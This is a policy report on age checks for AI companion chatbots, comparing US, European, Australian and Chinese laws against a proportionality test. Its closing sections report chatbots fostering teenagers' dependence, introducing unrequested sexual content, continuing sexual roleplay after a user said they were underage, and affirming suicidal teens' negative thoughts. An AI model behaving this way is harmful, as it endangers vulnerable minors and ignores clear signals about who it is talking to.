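# Age Assurance and Identity Verification on AI Companion Platforms

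## Companion services, ways of establishing age, and the proportionality test

A companion service is a product, or part of one, in which a chatbot has an ongoing friend-like, romantic or roleplay relationship with a user. Regulators in Europe and lawmakers in the United States increasingly expect the companies that run these services to know which of their users are children. Companies can check age in several ways, from asking users to tick a box to scanning a passport. Adults usually have to go through the same check, because the company cannot tell beforehand who is a child. Some of those adults use the service to discuss things they tell nobody else.

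### Companion services and relational use

Replika, run by the US company Luka, opened in 2017 and is among the best-known companion services. Its user base grew from 2 million in early 2018 to more than 30 million by August 2024, according to Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*. Users give the chatbot a name and an avatar and pick a type of relationship. The roles include confidant, therapist, romantic partner and mentor, according to *AI*, a 2025 press release from the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. Replika also keeps a memory of past conversations. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) puts Character.AI, Candy.AI and Nomi.AI in the same class, and Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, add Kindroid.

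US state laws define the category in much the same way. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), they usually describe a companion chatbot as one that simulates an ongoing human-like relationship by conversing naturally, remembering the user's preferences and keeping up a discussion of the user's personal life. Several states' definitions cover only chatbots that also ask personal or emotional questions unprompted. Most of the laws exempt systems with another primary purpose, such as customer service tools and virtual assistants.

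That exemption doesn't account for much relational use, which means using a chatbot for companionship, intimacy or emotional support, whatever purpose its maker advertises. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 202 people, half of them ChatGPT users and half Replika users, and interviewed 30. Some people confided in ChatGPT about their feelings, and some used Replika as a writing assistant. Everyone surveyed spent more than three hours a week with one of the two chatbots, so the findings describe committed users. Their paper also cites earlier studies in which about a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional companion. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company temporarily brought it back.

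Anyone drafting an age rule therefore has to choose whether to apply it only to products sold as companions or to relational use in any product. The first option misses teenagers who confide in a general assistant, while the second may require an age check for homework help. New York's latest statute, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes the broader approach and covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language, with exceptions for narrow-purpose tools.

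Many users start using companions because the people around them are unavailable, or because talking to them has gone badly. Sara Megan Kay, whom Axios interviewed, spent years trying to get what she needed from the people in her life before she found Replika in 2021, and now calls the chatbot her husband. She rejects the idea that users like her are deluded, saying, "We're lonely, not stupid." Eom and Renner heard similar stories from 20 adults in at least eight countries who had used companions for four months to five years. One, recently divorced, dealt with more than a hundred people a day at work but still missed deep conversation. Another had lost their father, the only person who had understood them.

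These people often tell the chatbot things they hold back elsewhere. One of Eom and Renner's participants used a companion at two in the morning to talk through anxieties too repetitive to bring to friends. An autistic participant, used to being judged for oversharing, felt safer sharing certain things with an AI. A third filtered less with the chatbot than with a therapist. Some had romantic or sexual relationships with their companions. Eom and Renner recruited from Reddit forums about AI companions and interviewed only adults, so the accounts show how intimate such conversations can become, but not how common that is or how children use the same products. They do establish that a companion service may hold a person's health worries, grief and sexual life in one file. Attaching a legal name to that file therefore carries a greater privacy risk than showing a driving licence to buy wine.

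### Five ways of establishing age

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age range. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) sorts these methods by the kind of evidence they use, following a scheme from an Australian trial of the technology.

| Method | How it works | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The user states an age and nobody checks it | Ticking a box marked "I am over 18" |
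| Age verification | An authoritative record supplies the age | Photographing a driving licence |
| Age estimation | Software predicts age from a physical trait, usually a face | Taking a selfie, which software judges roughly as a shop assistant judges a customer buying beer |
| Age inference | Software predicts age from behaviour | A social network flagging an account whose posts read like a schoolchild's |
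| Parental consent | A parent approves access | A parent accepting a request from a child's phone to open an app |

Users can verify their age by showing a document or by logging in to an organisation that already has their details, such as a bank or mobile phone company, and letting it confirm their age. When a user shows a document, the checker (the service itself or a specialist firm) often also asks for a selfie or short video to make sure that the document belongs to the user.

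Age estimation and age inference both predict a user's age. Estimation needs only an image or a recording, so a service can use it at sign-up. Inference needs a history of behaviour, which new users do not have, but it can continue for as long as the account exists. Lueks and colleagues think inference could help detect when a child has taken over an adult's account, so that the service could ask for stronger evidence. They expect social networks and chatbot platforms to have enough data for this, but think ordinary websites often will not.

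Parental consent differs from the other methods because it shows that an adult agrees and only indirectly how old the child is. It also depends on parents setting up the controls. Self-declaration is a borderline case too. Lueks and colleagues leave it out of their analysis because it involves no technical identification of minors, while Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026), in *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, count it as a form of age assurance. It is included here because it is the cheapest measure a service can adopt, and some services have not done even that. When the Garante examined Replika for its *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), its first order against the app, it found that sign-up asked for a name, an email address and a gender, and that nothing happened when a user then told the chatbot they were underage.

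Ma and colleagues reviewed 85 publications on age assurance for children and found that "age verification" could mean document checks, facial age estimates, self-reported ages or access rules. To make these methods comparable, they divide each check into four parts: the evidence, the component that evaluates it, the resulting claim about age, and the decision that follows. On a companion service, a user might photograph a passport (the evidence), a specialist firm might examine it (the evaluator) and report that the user is over 18 (the claim), and the service might then unlock romantic roleplay (the decision). Two products that both advertise "age verification" can differ in any of these parts.

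### Age and identity

Identity verification establishes who a person is. People tend to confuse it with age verification because the most familiar proof of age, an official document, proves both age and identity. The breakdown by Ma and colleagues helps distinguish the two. A government document and a typed birth date can both support the claim that the user is over a certain age, which is all the service needs to decide whether to let someone in. The service receives the other information on the document only because of the evidence chosen.

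Offline, the extra information on an identity card does little harm because a shop assistant glances at the card and hands it back. Online, the checker usually receives the full contents of the document, often with a photograph or video of its owner, and Lueks and colleagues point out that this exposes the user to leaks and profiling. Logging in through a bank avoids sending the document, but the bank may pass on a name or a full birth date where an age range would do, and in some designs it learns which services its customer visits. Estimating age from a face does not require a name, but Lueks and colleagues decline to call it privacy-friendly in general, since a face is itself sensitive data.

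However, a service can learn a user's age and nothing more. One technique is the age token, a digital statement such as "over 18" that carries no name or birth date. A trusted body checks the user's age once, and the user's device then presents the token to any service that asks for it. New York's 2026 statute similarly requires operators to offer at least one method that either avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

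A service can also collect some identifying information without learning a user's age, as Replika did in early 2023 when it asked for a name and an email address.

### The proportionality test

Proportionality is a legal standard for judging measures that limit people's rights for the sake of some other good. It grew up in German administrative law and spread from there to the European courts, as Lord Reed, president of the UK Supreme Court, explained in a lecture at Oxford, Reed (2026), in *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality*. British judges now use a version in four steps, which they took from a 1986 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada. In plain words, the steps are these questions, in this order:

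1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to the aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure have served the aim without unacceptably compromising it?
4. Does the harm to the people affected outweigh the good that the measure will do?

Under question three, an alternative counts only if it would still achieve the aim acceptably well, so the measure need not be the gentlest imaginable. Question four concerns the good that the measure itself will bring about, so a vital aim cannot justify a rule that barely advances it. Reed, following a Canadian chief justice, treats this final question as essential because the first three examine the measure in relation to its purpose, and only the fourth takes full account of how badly it affects people.

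Quila, a British case about marriage visas, illustrates the proportionality test. In 2008 the government raised the minimum age for a marriage visa from 18 to 21 to deter families from forcing young people to marry. The change also kept genuine young couples apart, and two of them challenged it. The UK Supreme Court ruled in October 2011, and UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011) reports that the couples won by a majority.

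Nobody doubted that preventing forced marriage was important, and the court accepted that the higher age was rationally connected to that aim. The rule, which Lord Wilson called a "sledge-hammer" in the main judgment, failed on questions three and four. In 2006 the government granted 3,940 marriage visas to people aged 18 to 20, while its Forced Marriage Unit supported 44 actual or potential victims of that age. Lord Wilson thought the comparison crude, since the unit saw only some of the cases. But even if the true number was ten times higher, a large majority of the couples would have been genuine, and the government had never tried to estimate how many of them the rule would separate.

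The government's case had real support. A charity that ran a helpline for victims reported that callers under 21 were relieved to have extra time to make up their minds. Lord Brown, who dissented, wanted the courts to leave the government much more room for judgement. Reed also cautions in his lecture against reading too much into cases like this one. A general rule can be proportionate even if it produces some hard cases, and courts give more weight to a balance that lawmakers have struck carefully. The government lost in Quila largely because it had to justify the rule and had weighed only one side of the balance.

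Like the visa rule, an age check for a chatbot burdens a large group to protect a smaller one within or beside it. The burdens differ greatly, since the visa rule could keep a couple apart for up to three years, whereas an age check causes an adult user a few minutes' inconvenience and a loss of privacy that depends on the method.

British human rights law applies the proportionality test to public authorities and not directly to private companies, but companies face similar demands from other sources. Lueks and colleagues note that European data protection guidance requires an age check to be proportionate to the risk, and that the European Commission's guidelines for online platforms call for the least intrusive method when several are comparably effective.

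### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

Most official action on companion services dates from 2025 or later, with New York and California leading in the United States, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

- February 2023: the Garante orders Replika's developer to stop processing Italian users' data.
- May 2025: New York becomes the first US state to regulate companion chatbots, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails*.
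- May 2025: the Garante announces a €5 million fine on Replika's developer.
- December 2025: Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media takes effect.
- June 2026: MultiState counts twelve US states with companion chatbot laws.
- September 2026: California's governor signs a law on assessing chatbots' risks to children.
- October 2026: eight US states sue OpenAI over alleged harm to children and deception of adults.
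- 28 October 2026: New York's governor signs a ban on "unsafe" companion features for under-18s, effective 1 January 2027.

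## What the law requires of companion services

Laws on companion services differ most in what triggers the duty to protect minors. Some, like California's, impose it only once the operator (the company that makes the chatbot available) knows that a user is a child. Others, like New York's, keep companion features off until the operator has determined that the user is an adult. The strictest proposals, including a US Senate bill, would check every account and bar minors. One case for comparing these models is a 15-year-old who signs up for a romantic companion app and enters a birth date that makes them 19.

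### Duties that begin with knowledge: California's SB 243

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", such as by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not how it is advertised, so a general assistant could be covered. The law exempts customer service tools, video game characters that can talk only about the game, and smart speakers that do not sustain a relationship. In *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*, the law firm Perkins Coie warns that the line between a companion and a purely functional chatbot may not always be clear.

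Operators owe some duties to all users. They must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. They must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm that includes referring users in distress to a crisis service. They must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

Three further duties apply only when the operator "knows" a user is a minor. The operator must disclose that the user is talking to an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the AI from producing sexually explicit images or stating that the minor should engage in sexual conduct. The last duty does not cover written erotic roleplay without such a statement.

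The statute does not require anyone to find out a user's age, so a 15-year-old can get the adult version of the app. If the teenager later mentions a ninth-grade maths test, the statute does not settle whether the operator now "knows" the user is a minor when no employee has read the chat log. Operators also have little reason to ask about age, since every honest answer from a child creates new duties. Under this rule, a sign-up form with no question about age, like Replika's in early 2023, would have been the cheapest design. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, most state companion laws use the wider phrase "knows or has reason to believe", which leaves less room for deliberate ignorance.

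SB 243 does not require adults to give up anything. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

### Features locked until the user is found to be an adult: New York

New York's latest statute, the State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), bars operators from providing "unsafe AI companion features" to any user until they have determined that the user is not a minor. Operators got about nine weeks' notice of its effective date, 1 January 2027.

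The statute lists twelve kinds of feature. They cover a chatbot that does any of the following:

- suggests that it is human, is alive or has emotions
- states or implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
- presents output as its own opinions or makes emotional appeals
- flatters the user
- raises the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response
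- uses information about the user's health or personal matters from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before
- deceives minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature
- simulates companionship in some other way that the attorney general has identified by regulation
- promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help
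- puts user engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails
- produces or facilitates sexually explicit material

Most people would want to keep the last four kinds of output from children. The others cover much of what defines a companion, and some cover ordinary conversation. A homework assistant that tells a pupil "I think your opening paragraph is brilliant" has arguably offered both an opinion and flattery. The ban applies to features that generate such outputs "at any point" in an interaction. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, which could complicate enforcement.

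The exceptions for narrow-purpose tools do not cover general assistants, because a research or customer service tool qualifies only if it cannot respond on other topics.

The trigger is awkwardly drafted. The statute protects a "covered minor", defined as a user whom the operator actually knows to be a minor, which sounds like California's rule. But before providing the features, an operator must also have used a permissible method to determine that the user is not a covered minor. The Business Council of New York State, in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier draft, complained that the two standards conflict and that the bill in effect imposes age verification on everyone. Fox Rothschild reads the final bill in much the same way, calling it a shift towards affirmative age assurance. The rules on evidence support this reading, because an operator may rely on a user's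 claim to be a minor but not on a claim to be an adult. In New York, the app must therefore withhold romance, flattery and long-term memory from the 15-year-old who gives a false birth date, until it has better evidence that the user is an adult.

The age check controls access only to the twelve features, so a teenager can still use the chatbot, as can an adult who declines the check. An operator could also avoid checks by removing those features for everyone in New York. That is plausible for a general assistant but hardly possible for an app that sells romance.

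Until state regulations on age assurance take effect, the statute sets its own requirements. The method must reasonably guard against circumvention and keep as little information as reasonably possible. The operator must offer more than one method, and one of them must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports the first of these options as a requirement. Under the statute, an operator could offer two document checks as its only methods if an outside firm ran one of them and told the operator only that the user was over 18. A user without a passport or driving licence would then be unable to verify their age.

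The operator must delete the information it collects for the check immediately after the attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeds, and may not use it for anything else. The only exception is data that state or federal law requires it to keep. The text does not mention the result of the check. Operators may presumably record that an account belongs to an adult, since they would otherwise have to repeat the check at every visit.

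New York's attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, repayment of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. An operator cannot shift this liability to users through its terms of service. The law does not cover users who are physically outside New York, so an operator that wants to follow its requirements only for users in the state must also determine where its users are.

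### Accounts for adults only: the GUARD Act

Twenty US senators from both parties introduced the *GUARD Act* in October 2025. The original text required an account and an age check for nearly every AI chatbot. The version that reached the Senate calendar on 11 May 2026 limits both requirements to AI companions. It defines these as chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction by showing persistent affection, engaging with the user's emotional disclosures, or keeping up a persona they present as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. Even this narrower version could cover a general assistant that people confide in.

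On the day the bill took effect, 180 days after enactment, operators would freeze every existing companion account, including those of long-time adult users, until a check showed that the user was an adult. New users would go through the same check at sign-up, and operators would repeat it periodically. Anyone the check identified as a minor could not open or keep an account, even with a parent's approval.

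Under the bill, operators could accept a government document, or age information from a bank, a device's operating system or an app store if that source had derived the age from a verified form of identification. Methods such as facial age estimation could qualify only under a final category, "any other commercially reasonable method". Ticking a box or entering a birth date would not be enough on its own. Unlike New York's law, the bill does not require operators to offer an alternative to identity documents.

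Its rule on deletion is also weaker. Operators and their contractors could keep age data for as long as is reasonably necessary to verify age "or maintain compliance with this Act". With repeated checks and fines of up to $250,000 per violation, a cautious lawyer could read that phrase as permission to keep much of the data. The bill forbids them to share or sell it. Separate criminal offences, also with fines of up to $250,000, would cover knowingly or recklessly making available a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to attempt suicide.

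The GUARD Act had not become law by late October 2026, when LaCasse described the states as acting in place of the federal government. In August, a Senate committee advanced four separate or overlapping child-safety proposals, some of them on chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. They compete with a House-passed package that several senators have called "toothless".

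Federal legislation could also weaken the state laws. The GUARD Act would leave in place any state law at least as protective as itself, but a separate draft that senators were negotiating in September would override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Operators in New York should still plan for 1 January, because a draft has no legal force.

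### California's replacement, with a way to avoid checks

California has abandoned the model of SB 243. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. *SB 1119* (2026), the enacted text as reproduced by the legislative tracking service GovBuddy, lets operators choose between determining each user's age and giving every user the protections meant for children.

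An operator that chooses to determine ages must start with the age bracket that the user's operating system or app store supplies under another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act. If that fails, the operator uses the age determination required by the state's rules on addictive social media feeds. The local news site DanvilleSanRamon reports that another of the September laws expands and revises California's age-checking requirements.

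A child may use a companion in California under conditions that only a parent can relax. By default, the chatbot does not carry memories between conversations, sends no push notifications, and stops after one hour per session and two hours per day. For users aged 16 and over, the law allows saved conversations that the user can resume, as long as the operator does not build a lasting profile from them. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be sentient, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, praising excessively or discouraging breaks. They may not sell a child's data or use the child's conversations to target advertising at the child.

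Many of these items also appear on New York's list, but California requires operators only to take reasonable measures to prevent the behaviour, while New York bans the features outright. California also lets parents turn memory back on, which New York does not.

A service that treats every user as a child does not need to collect evidence of age, which matters for proportionality. This option suits a general assistant well enough, but a romantic companion service could not use it and remain romantic, because the ban on expressing romantic interest would then cover adults too. Services that exclude children must still determine age and publish a description of how they do it, but most of the other requirements do not apply to them.

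SB 1119 deletes SB 243's three duties towards known minors (legislative digest, CalMatters, 2026) and sets no delayed date for the deletion. According to GovBuddy, most California laws take effect on the following 1 January, but the new restrictions on features, memory and advertising begin on 1 July 2027. For the first half of 2027, then, an operator would seem to have no statutory duty in California to remind a known 12-year-old to take a break. The duty to determine age has no delayed date, although most of the protections that depend on it do. Operators would be wise to keep the old reminders running in the meantime.

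Under SB 1119, prosecutors can seek $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and children who suffer actual harm can sue. The bill has no rule on deleting age data. Operators must preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years if a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with the chatbot, or if the operator has notified a parent of an imminent threat.

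### Rules outside the United States

None of the European laws below was written for companion services, so the first step in Europe is to determine whether a given product is covered.

In the European Union, Article 28 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can access to protect their privacy, safety and security through appropriate and proportionate measures. The article does not require platforms to process extra personal data just to find out whether a user is a minor. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' information and disseminates it to the public. A site where users publish characters for others to talk to probably meets that definition, but an app where each user talks privately to a chatbot may not.

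The European Commission published guidelines on Article 28 in July 2025. They are not binding, but they show how the Commission will judge compliance. They set five criteria for a method of age assurance:

- accuracy, meaning how well it determines age
- reliability, meaning whether it works consistently in real conditions
- robustness, meaning how hard it is to get round
- non-intrusiveness, meaning how little it affects users' privacy and other rights
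- non-discrimination, meaning whether it works for everyone

The Commission considers self-declaration neither accurate nor robust enough. The guidelines recommend age verification for pornography, gambling and services whose terms exclude under-18s because of risks to minors, which would include an adults-only companion platform. Where the risk is moderate, age estimation can be enough. The criteria conflict, since a passport check is accurate but intrusive, and the guidelines leave platforms to balance them according to risk.

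Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 has a similar gap. According to Ofcom, the communications regulator, the Act covers a chatbot service if users can share content or their own chatbots with one another, if the chatbot searches several websites, or if it can generate pornography. A chatbot that does none of these things and only talks one-to-one is not covered. Services that allow pornography or content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders must keep children away from it with "highly effective" age assurance, which Ofcom defines as technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. Ofcom accepts photo identification, facial age estimation and checks through a bank or mobile network, among other methods, but not self-declaration. In January 2026 it began investigating Novi, which runs a companion service, over its age checks for pornography. The following month the government promised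 to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content.

Australia explicitly covers companion chatbots in industry codes that its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered in September 2025 and that took effect in March 2026. Companion chatbots capable of producing sexually explicit material, or material promoting suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, must confirm that users are adults before providing it. Breaches carry penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The codes restrict types of content, so a chatbot may remember a child's birthday and tell the child it misses them without breaching these content rules, whereas New York treats both as features to withhold from children.

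Italy applied general data protection law to companion services when the Garante fined Replika's developer under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The authority found that in February 2023 the company had no valid legal basis for processing users' data, gave them an inadequate privacy notice, and had no age check although it claimed to exclude minors. It also found the age check introduced since then deficient. The decision concerned only this company's conduct and did not prescribe a particular method of checking age. Its lesson for operators elsewhere in the EU is that if their terms of service exclude minors, they have to enforce that exclusion.

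The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on human-like AI interaction services for comment in December 2025. Providers would need a guardian's explicit consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. They would also have to identify likely minors who had not disclosed their age and switch them to a restricted mode, with a channel for appeals. To identify these minors, a provider has to analyse what users write, which is a heavy intrusion into private conversations. Guardians could see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and limit time and spending. The draft also included a reminder for users of any age after two hours of continuous use.

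### Whether the US Constitution allows these laws

The First Amendment limits US lawmakers' power to restrict speech, and adults can object that an age check hinders their access to speech they have a right to receive. Whether the law survives depends largely on how strictly a court examines it. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it, and few laws survive. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government needs only an important interest, as long as the law does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny is close to the most demanding form of the third proportionality question.

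In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring websites to verify users' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The court applied intermediate scrutiny. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that states' power to keep minors from material that is obscene for them includes ordinary means of enforcement, such as requiring proof of age. He reasoned that adults have a right to see the material but not to avoid the age check, so the law burdened their speech only incidentally. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that strict scrutiny should apply because the law burdened adults' access to protected speech based on its content.

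This reasoning fits sexual roleplay with a chatbot fairly well, so it would support the sexual item on New York's list and the GUARD Act's offence concerning sexually explicit conduct. It does not extend easily to the rest, because the majority relied on a category of speech that minors have no right to receive, and friendly conversation, flattery and remembering someone's worries are not in any such category. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to create a new category of speech that is unprotected only for children.

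Defenders of the laws also argue that a chatbot's output may not be speech in the constitutional sense. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's suit against Character.AI over her son's death, declined to hold at that early stage that the output was speech. Defenders argue too that memory, notifications and session limits are product features, which a state may regulate without regard to any message. That argument is stronger for California's two-hour default than for New York's rule against a chatbot's "personal opinions", which can hardly be applied without examining what the chatbot said. States can also regulate deception, which helps justify rules on chatbots that claim to be human.

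So *Paxton* alone probably cannot justify requiring an age check for companion chat that is not sexual. Such a law would have to rest on one of these other arguments or survive strict scrutiny. The GUARD Act seems to have been drafted with this in mind, because its findings describe protecting children from AI companions as a "compelling governmental interest", a term from the strict scrutiny test. The bill and New York's statute both also provide that if a court strikes down one part, the rest stands. In New York that could leave an age check for sexual content and little else. The vague wording that Gluck criticised is open to a separate challenge, since a law must give fair notice of what it forbids.

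### The rules side by side

| Jurisdiction | Trigger | What is restricted | Accepted proof | What must be deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (in force 2026) | Operator knows the user is a minor | Explicit images and urging sexual conduct; break reminders required | No check required | No rule on age data |
| California, SB 1119 (child protections from July 2027) | User identified as a child, or operator protects everyone | Romance, claims of sentience, encouraging emotional reliance; memory and long sessions off by default | Age bracket from device or app store, then the state's addictive-feed rules | No rule on age data; some self-harm records kept at least three years |
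| New York, S9051-B (from January 2027) | Any user not yet found to be an adult | Twelve companion features | More than one reasonable method, one of them without government ID or anonymous to the operator | Information collected for the check, immediately |
| US federal, GUARD Act (bill) | Every companion account | All companion use by minors | ID, account data derived from ID, or another commercially reasonable method | Age data no longer needed for verification or compliance |
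| European Union, Digital Services Act | Platform accessible to minors | Depends on the risk | Verification for high risk, estimation for moderate risk | Data no longer needed, under the GDPR |
| United Kingdom, Online Safety Act | Covered service that allows pornography or self-harm content | Children's access to that content | Any "highly effective" method | Data no longer needed, under UK data protection law |
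| Australia, eSafety codes | Companion able to produce restricted material | Sexual, suicide, self-harm and eating disorder material for minors | Age assurance beyond self-declaration | Data no longer needed, under the Privacy Act |
| Italy, Replika decision | Processing of personal data without a legal basis or an effective age check | The unlawful processing | No method prescribed | Data no longer needed, under the GDPR |
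| China, December 2025 draft | Known or suspected minor | Emotional companionship without a guardian's consent | Provider's own recognition of minors, with appeal | A minor's chat history, at a guardian's request |

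## Deciding whether an age check is warranted

New York's law settles this question for the operators it covers. Other operators, and lawmakers considering a similar rule, still have to decide whether an age check is justified. Two of the four proportionality questions bear most directly on that decision. One is whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting people's rights. Protecting children clearly can be, so the dispute is over how much AI companions harm them. The other is whether a less intrusive measure would protect minors about as well.

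### Three positions

The sponsors of the New York law and the GUARD Act want to keep minors out of simulated relationships, which they consider dangerous even if the chatbot never produces anything sexual. The findings in the current Senate version of the GUARD Act include the claim that companions can manipulate emotions in ways that "exploit the developmental vulnerabilities of minors". Senator Josh Hawley, the bill's lead sponsor, says chatbots build relationships with children through "fake empathy", in a statement on the website Capitol Releases.

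Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that helped develop the New York bill, says in its fact sheet *Advanced AI Chatbots* that chatbots simulate intimacy by mirroring users' emotions, persistently validating them and always being available. It says this speeds up attachment and can displace a child's real relationships. The group adds that a pupil who starts with homework and moves on to personal topics is more likely to mistake the replies for advice from a trusted friend.

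If the problem is affectionate conversation itself, a content filter cannot solve it. Operators also can't count on children to identify themselves, so they have to check everyone. Supporters also doubt that companies will fix their products voluntarily. Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved* quotes the GUARD Act's co-author telling fellow senators "I'm done with 'trust us'" and citing the experience of social media.

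European regulators, including the European Commission and Ofcom, favor matching age checks to the risk of each feature. Under the Commission's guidelines, platforms should also consider whether other measures would already keep minors safe, and should check age only for the risky parts of a service if the rest is harmless. A companion app following this approach might require an age check for sexual roleplay but not for ordinary chat.

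The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes checking every user's age. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* proposes that parents mark a child's device once with a "child flag", which apps with age-restricted content would have to look for. It also recommends better parental controls and crisis referrals for suicidal users. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) argues that many companions can help minors as tutors, coaches or therapists, and that the bill takes the decision away from parents. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation also oppose mandatory age verification, mainly because of its effect on adults' privacy and anonymity.

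These camps disagree about values, but also about facts, such as how dangerous an affectionate chatbot is to a teenager and how well the other safeguards work.

### How many minors confide in chatbots

Most American teenagers have used a chatbot, but estimates of how many confide in chatbots range from about one in eight to one in three.

The figure that campaigners quote most often comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). Half of the survey's 1,060 respondents, aged 13 to 17, used companions regularly. According to EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025), 719 respondents came from a panel recruited by random sampling and 341 from one that was not. Robb, one of the survey's researchers, told Education Week (2025) that because the total was so high, some teenagers may have counted general chatbots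 such as ChatGPT, although the question defined AI companions. Robb still thought that many children were using companions.

Other surveys asked what teenagers do with chatbots, which avoids the problem of defining a companion. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, a survey of 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025, found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Six months later, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 37% of AI users had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI. That is about 32% of all 1,204 children surveyed, aged 9 to 17. Much of the gap between 12% and 32% is probably due to wording, since a child can discuss a personal problem without looking for emotional support.

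The 2026 survey also found that 17% of the children who had used chatbots had seen or read something they felt was wrong or not meant for someone their age. The question did not distinguish sexual content from other kinds, or companion apps from general assistants.

Loneliness rose with AI use, with 54% of daily users feeling lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media points out that this could be because lonely children seek support from AI or because heavy use displaces healthier ways of coping. Surveys like these can show that relational use is common enough for lawmakers to care about, but not that it causes harm.

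### The lawsuits

The most serious allegations come from parents whose children died. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself, alleging that the company's chatbots had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship. Adam Raine's family blames ChatGPT for his suicide. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that a sponsor of the New York law cited the Raine family's allegation in the final debate.

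Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with families, so no court decided whether the chatbots caused a death.

The suicide cases still carry some weight as evidence because the conversations survive. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) describes the transcripts in the best-known cases as intimate, highly affirming and sometimes in agreement with the teenager's negative thoughts. A transcript can establish that a product failed badly with a suicidal child, but not that the child would otherwise have lived, since teenagers may turn to chatbots because they are already in despair. Most teenagers now use chatbots, so some of those who die by suicide will have used one whether or not it had any effect.

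Garcia's case also shows that an age check may do little by itself. Character.AI accepted users aged 13 and over when her son was using it, so verifying that he was 14 would have changed nothing unless the company had also given teenagers a different product.

### Teenagers' own accounts

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi looked for less extreme harms in teenagers' Reddit posts about chatbots. For *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), they collected 895,600 posts from 260 forums and used keywords to find the ones about attachment, distress or overuse. A language model then classified posts by whether the writer was probably aged 13 to 17, using clues such as a stated age or a mention of teachers and exams. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the posts it labelled as teenagers' were labelled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of the posts it should have found. The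 final set had 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Software grouped the quotations by topic, and two researchers arranged the 53 useful topics into seven themes.

Many of the accounts describe dependence. One user gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another had a panic attack when the site was down. Some felt guilty about leaving. One wrote that pursuing someone at school seemed to hurt the chatbot, though the user knew it wasn't real. Others kept paying for a subscription they couldn't bear to lose.

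Chatbots often introduced sexual content that users had not asked for. One user who set up a character as a parent found that it kept making the relationship sexual. Another said during roleplay that they were underage, and the chatbot continued the roleplay with sexual language and unwanted physical contact. In that case, the product failed to act on age information already in the conversation.

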